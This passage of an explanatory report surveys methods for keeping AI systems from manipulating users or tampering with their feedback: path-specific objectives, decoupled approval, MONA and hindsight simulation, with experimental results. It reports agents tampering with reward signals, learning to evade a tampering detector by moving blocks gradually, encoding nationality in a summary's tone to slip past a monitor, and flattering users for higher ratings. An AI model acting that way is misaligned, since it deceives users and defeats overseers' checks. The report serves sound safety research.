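A high score also isn't necessarily bad, because a judge should revise its answer when given a better argument. Input from a peer mostly made judges more accurate at detecting sarcasm, the hardest of the three tasks, but generally less accurate at classifying a text as positive or negative. The experiment covered only single exchanges about choices between two options, and the models were far from the most capable available. An AI judge's scores also can't fill in the missing ratings for human users.

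### Scoring the agent as if the person had not changed

If a developer can estimate the rating of 3.4, they can train the system on that instead of on the 4.3. Farquhar and colleagues propose this for what they call delicate states, which are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political beliefs are an example, because few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage. Another example is the price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately.

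Their method divides the state of the world at each step into an ordinary part S and a delicate part Z. In the full causal diagram, the agent's actions affect both parts, S affects later values of Z, and both parts affect the reward. The developer then makes a subgraph, a copy of the diagram without the arrows that run from actions or from S to later values of Z. No path in the subgraph runs from an action through Z to the reward, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, an agent trained on it has no incentive to control Z.

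The arrows still exist in the real world, but the agent's score ignores them. Its path-specific objective is, apart from a constant,

U(a, Z(ā)).

U is the total reward, a is the action being considered and ā is a default action. Z(ā) is how the delicate state would have developed under the default. In the example of the four ratings, if the old system is the default, the new system scores 3.4, a gain of 0.4. The objective therefore counts the whole joint part as influence. By contrast, the penalised recommender described earlier still receives some credit for what users value after they have changed.

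Training works as follows:

1. The developer decides which parts of the state are delicate and chooses a default.
2. A simulator or a simpler rule forecasts how the delicate state would develop under that default.
3. The agent tries an action, and the program calculates the reward using the forecast instead of the delicate state that the action would produce.
4. Training makes actions with high calculated rewards more likely.

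The forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the developer trusts, using a rule for how the state normally develops, or freezing the state at its current value. The redesigned recommender that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions freezes the state.

In a small demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. With the path-specific objective, the program scores the short path as if the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

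But if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because the program freezes the state again at each decision and the person is now in the river. Farquhar and colleagues want the agent to adapt like this. The same rule could be less desirable with a human rater, because an assistant that had accidentally made someone gullible could then benefit from it.

### The recommender experiment

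Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with twenty recommenders, ten types of reader and ten types of article. They kept the population-based training, which copies the best recommenders and had made readers' interests change faster in the original experiment.

The experiment treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. To choose which recommenders to copy, the program scored them as if readers' interests had followed a default course. One version of this default kept the initial interests, another simulated a random recommender, and a third assumed that each reader's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

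All three versions reduced the change in interests by the end of training compared with ordinary scoring, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The random-recommender default did slightly better than the other two.

But readers' interests still changed, even when the site showed articles at random, because in this simulation every article makes readers more interested in its topic. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often, so it changes readers faster even if it has no incentive to. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, caused less change at first but more in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

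### Influence that remains without an incentive

Removing an incentive prevents deliberate manipulation but not accidental harm, so the objective protects people only if their delicate state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues define a stable state as one that is unlikely to suffer from actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare it to a software project that can't be deleted until someone types a phrase, which prevents accidents but not sabotage. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. This is an empirical claim, and the readers on the simulated news site aren't stable in this sense.

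A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example that shows what the method can do. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click on. They click on each cat post with a probability of 50%. They click on a first panda post with a probability of only 40%, but doing so makes them love pandas, and they then click on every later panda post. The expected numbers of clicks are

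five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97

five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2.

An ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent using the path-specific objective shows cats, because the objective scores every panda post at the original 40%, for a total of 0.66. The user therefore doesn't change.

But if the user would have clicked on panda posts 60% of the time from the start, the path-specific score for pandas would be 1.38, higher than the score for cats. The agent would then show pandas and the user would come to love them anyway, just as the moderate became a partisan in the earlier example. A developer who wants to prevent that change has to limit it separately, for example with an influence budget.

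Armstrong and Gorman describe a less obvious failure. A mobile game can match a new player against a stronger one who has an expensive sword. The player loses, wrongly concludes that the sword made the difference, and buys it. A designer could score the matchmaker on the purchases it predicts the player would make if their opinion of the sword hadn't changed. But the player also learns about the game from the match, and the score still includes the effect of that learning. If what players learn is correlated with how much they overrate the sword, the matchmaker can learn to act as if it were manipulating their opinion.

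The researchers who developed the concept of control incentives accepted in reply that an AI system may still influence people as a side effect. They added "instrumental" to the name to make this distinction clearer.

### What the developer has to get right

An error in the forecast can lead to bad recommendations, but it gives the agent no incentive to change the listener, because nothing the agent does affects the forecast. For example, given a wrong forecast that a folk fan would have come to prefer jazz, the agent will simply recommend jazz. An error in the causal diagram can leave an incentive to manipulate in place. If the diagram omits the listener's mood, and mood affects clicks, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate that mood. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the real world into variables is difficult, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding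 what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

The developer also needs to justify the choice of default. If the default is an existing assistant that already flatters people, the new assistant's score will come from imagined users who have grown used to flattery. The new assistant then has no incentive to make users fonder of flattery, but it may still score higher by flattering them.

A path-specific objective can also remove the reward for helpful influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this kind of objective in two small games. In one, an agent could bluff an opponent into not attacking, and the path-specific objective made it act honestly. In the other, the agent knew a number and its partner had to bet on it. The agent was rewarded when the partner bet correctly, although in 10% of rounds it could earn more by misleading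 the partner. The agent could earn reward only by influencing its partner, so it learned nothing when trained with the path-specific objective.

Sahbane and colleagues did better in this game with a method called shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. The agent learned to report the number honestly. But the check goes through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. Shielding also has to start from a policy already known to be safe.

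A tutoring system poses the same problem as the betting game, because its purpose is to change what pupils know. If all of a pupil's beliefs count as delicate, the objective gives the tutor no credit for teaching. The developer could treat knowledge of algebra as ordinary and the pupil's opinion of the tutor as delicate. But pupils who learn more may also think better of their tutor, and the objective would exclude the part of the rise in ratings that comes from this better opinion, even though good teaching produced it.

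## Collecting feedback so that influencing it does not pay

A developer who scores an assistant as if its users had not changed needs to forecast what those users would otherwise have been like. Researchers have also tried changing how people give feedback so that a system gains nothing by influencing it. They vary which action people judge, how many future steps count towards the score, and what people know when they judge.

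### Asking about a different action

One way to protect feedback is to collect it before the agent acts. The agent describes an action, a supervisor scores it, and the agent then carries it out, so the action can't corrupt its own score. But a supervisor has to be available at every step.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the answer only to make the action it asked about more or less likely. The supervisor's approval already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so training needs to consider only the current step.

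Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to any approval given at that step. If the supervisor always judges the action that the agent carries out, tampering scores 5 and working scores 1, so training favours tampering.

Now suppose the agent carries out tampering with probability p and the supervisor judges an independently drawn action. On average, tampering adds 5p to the score of whichever action the supervisor judges:

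tampering: 0 + 5p

working: 1 + 5p.

Working leads by 1 whatever p is, so training makes tampering rarer even if the agent starts out doing it most of the time.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval, provided the corruption adds a fixed amount in each state of the world, whichever action the agent asks about. They concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise approval only for themselves. Suppose tampering adds 5 only when the question is about tampering, so that working scores 1 and tampering scores 5p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. Training then favours tampering only if the agent already tampers more than 20% of the time.

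A chat assistant that puts its users in a good mood might raise their ratings of all replies about equally, in which case decoupling would remove the benefit. But an assistant that convinces users that flattery is honest praise raises the ratings of flattery in particular, and decoupling would not prevent that. People also have to read a reply to rate it, so the reply can influence its own rating even if the assistant never uses it in a real conversation.

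### Apples, blocks and a detector

The experiment used the simulated room described earlier, where an agent collects apples and can corrupt its feedback by moving blocks. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large one, worth 10, was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average value of the apples collected:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
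|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

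Much of the improvement came without decoupling. Agents trained on approval for the current step tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one version to the rate of an agent that had secure rewards and so no reason to tamper.

The detector had caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Filtering the booking assistant's training data with another language model had a similar weakness.

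The agents trained for about 100 million steps, with a judgement at each one. A person giving one judgement a second, day and night, would need just over three years. Many of the runs levelled off much sooner, and Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. In their own experiment, the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards rather than from people, so it was far more reliable than a person's would be. Decoupling also makes a human supervisor's job harder, since they have to judge actions whose results they never see.

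### How many future steps should count

The approval-trained agents had no reason to prepare for later tampering because only the current step counted. With longer horizons, influence can become worthwhile even if it greatly reduces reward at first. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and never returns to the original one after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward by changing the person than by never doing so, every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change them.

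This condition is weak because it can hold even when the improvement is small and the initial loss is large. For example, suppose a site loses 100 clicks by giving a user a new taste, after which the user clicks 11 times a day instead of 10. The site recovers the lost clicks after 100 days, so the change increases total clicks over any longer horizon.

Shortening the horizon can create other incentives, such as an incentive to show clickbait. Suppose ordinary headlines get 5 clicks a day from a reader. Clickbait gets 8 on the first day, but the reader then loses trust in the site and clicks only 3 times a day. Clickbait gets more clicks than ordinary headlines over one day (8 versus 5) and over two (11 versus 10), but fewer over three (14 versus 15). According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

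After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it collected and used feedback. This makes sense for harm that users eventually notice, such as advice they come to regret. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues for collecting feedback over longer periods.

Using long-term satisfaction as feedback does little to prevent changes that users come to like. Over months, an assistant could raise satisfaction by lowering people's standards or making them depend on it. A longer horizon helps in the clickbait example because the harm eventually reduces clicks, but it makes the problem worse in the new-taste example because the change increases clicks.

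The effect of collecting feedback later depends on how a developer uses it. Asking users about one reply a month later, and adjusting only that kind of reply, adds information that wasn't available at the time. Adding up a month of ratings and crediting each reply with all the ratings that followed it also rewards the assistant for preparing users to give higher ratings. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which method it had in mind. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning long-term measures, such as users' loss of skills, into constraints or rewards for training. A developer who did this would have to check that an assistant couldn't improve the measure without helping the user.

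### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", separates the horizon of the training from the foresight of the person overseeing it. Training makes each action more or less likely according to

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how much the action will help later. Rewards the agent earns in later steps don't count towards the current step.

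Suppose a user rates three replies in a row out of 10. Honest replies get 7 each, or 21 in total. If the first reply is flattering, it gets 6, but the user then warms to the assistant and gives the next two replies 9 each, for a total of 24. Training on the total favours flattery, while training each reply on its own rating favours honesty, because the first reply gets 7 if it is honest and 6 if it is flattering.

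Short-sighted training alone would also discourage a clarifying question that scores 5 now but leads to better answers. If the overseer expects the question to help and adds 3 points of approval, the question scores 8 and beats the honest reply. But if the flattering reply scored 9 immediately, it would score highest under this method too, unless the overseer recognised the flattery and marked it down. *MONA* therefore does not claim to solve sycophancy within a single reply.

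The method stopped a language model from writing trivial tests for its own code, as described earlier. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

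Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh teacher's, and the monitor rarely flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with the new method scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its score.

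This protection depends on the overseer basing approval on predicted consequences rather than observed outcomes. When the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used its result as approval, the hidden signals came back. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone.

### How good the approval has to be

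The method loses nothing if approval is perfect, because the best action at each step is then also the best in the long run. But it misses good strategies that an ordinary overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested less-than-ideal approval in a small grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can obstruct the camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this tampering in 91.5% of episodes. With ideal approval, the agent never tampered and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

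Heath replaced the ideal approval with predictions learned from examples. In the best run, the agent did not tamper, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a block has little chance to tamper, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

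People's approval can be unreliable too. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), better information prevented many mistakes, but not all. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests from AI agents when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw a chronological log with more information, and 24.2% when a display organised the same facts around the consequences. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the display of consequences.

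### Showing people the outcome first

Hindsight simulation, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, lets people see a likely outcome before they rate an assistant. In their shopping experiment, it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as finding out that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
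3. The customer rates the assistant with this result in mind.
4. Training favours the kind of conversation that gets the better rating.

Unlike a customer's own prediction, the simulation draws on product information that the conversation can't change. Even the assistant's own model can run the simulation if its prompt leaves out what the assistant told the customer. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant can't cause them by misleading the customer.

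Training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on ratings made with hindsight produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, trained on simulated feedback with or without hindsight. Each person had to find a product that met a given requirement. They rated the assistant out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met it, and buyers could then return the product, which counted as regret:

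| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so an A/B test that relied on them would have missed the difference between the assistants. But the participants were shopping to meet assigned requirements and didn't have to live with what they bought.

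The method also has to simulate far enough ahead. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, ignoring later consequences causes an error of, in theory, at most about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This calculation assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. Hindsight can correct a customer's mistaken belief about a television, but if an assistant has changed what the customer wants, the customer may be sincerely pleased with the outcome.

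*MONA* objects that because hindsight feedback rewards outcomes, it can bring back the problem found in the loan experiment. A simulated customer is much like the frozen model that made the loan decisions, in that the assistant can learn to steer it towards whatever scores well. This is harmless if the score captures everything that matters. But if the simulation checks only screen resolution, an assistant could learn to recommend 8K televisions that soon break down. Hindsight feedback is therefore safest where outcomes are easy to check, while an overseer's predictions may be safer where the score for outcomes is unreliable.

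Developers can sometimes use real outcomes instead of simulated ones. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict events whose results are already known, and hides any information from after the prediction date. Because the events have already happened, the model's forecasts can't cause them, the way a forecast of bankruptcy might cause a bankruptcy. This works for forecasts, but a developer can't use past events to find out how a user would have responded to new advice.

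### Costs and use in practice

The methods need different information in advance, and they give up different kinds of performance:

| Method | What the developer needs | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Accurate judgements of actions that the agent may not carry out | About 7% of the return with secure rewards, in the best version |
| Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval | Accurate predictions of how each step will help later | None with perfect approval, otherwise good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
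| Hindsight simulation | A model of people's choices and their outcomes | Lower immediate satisfaction with simulated customers, but almost no difference with real people |

None of these papers reports using its method on a deployed system. Decoupled approval has been demonstrated only in simulation, and hindsight simulation has been tested in a study with hypothetical purchases. *MONA* advised developers in January 2025 not to use its method yet, because they could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. That reason weakens as systems become more capable.

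In the booking example, decoupled approval would help if the assistant tampered with the record of its ratings, and hindsight would expose a false claim that a flight was booked. Training each message separately would remove the reward for spending several messages preparing a user to give up the trip. But a single message might change the user's mind, and an overseer might approve it as a sensible question about the weather. Hindsight might not expose it either, since no booking would have failed. A developer would need a separate constraint, such as an influence budget, to limit that kind of influence.
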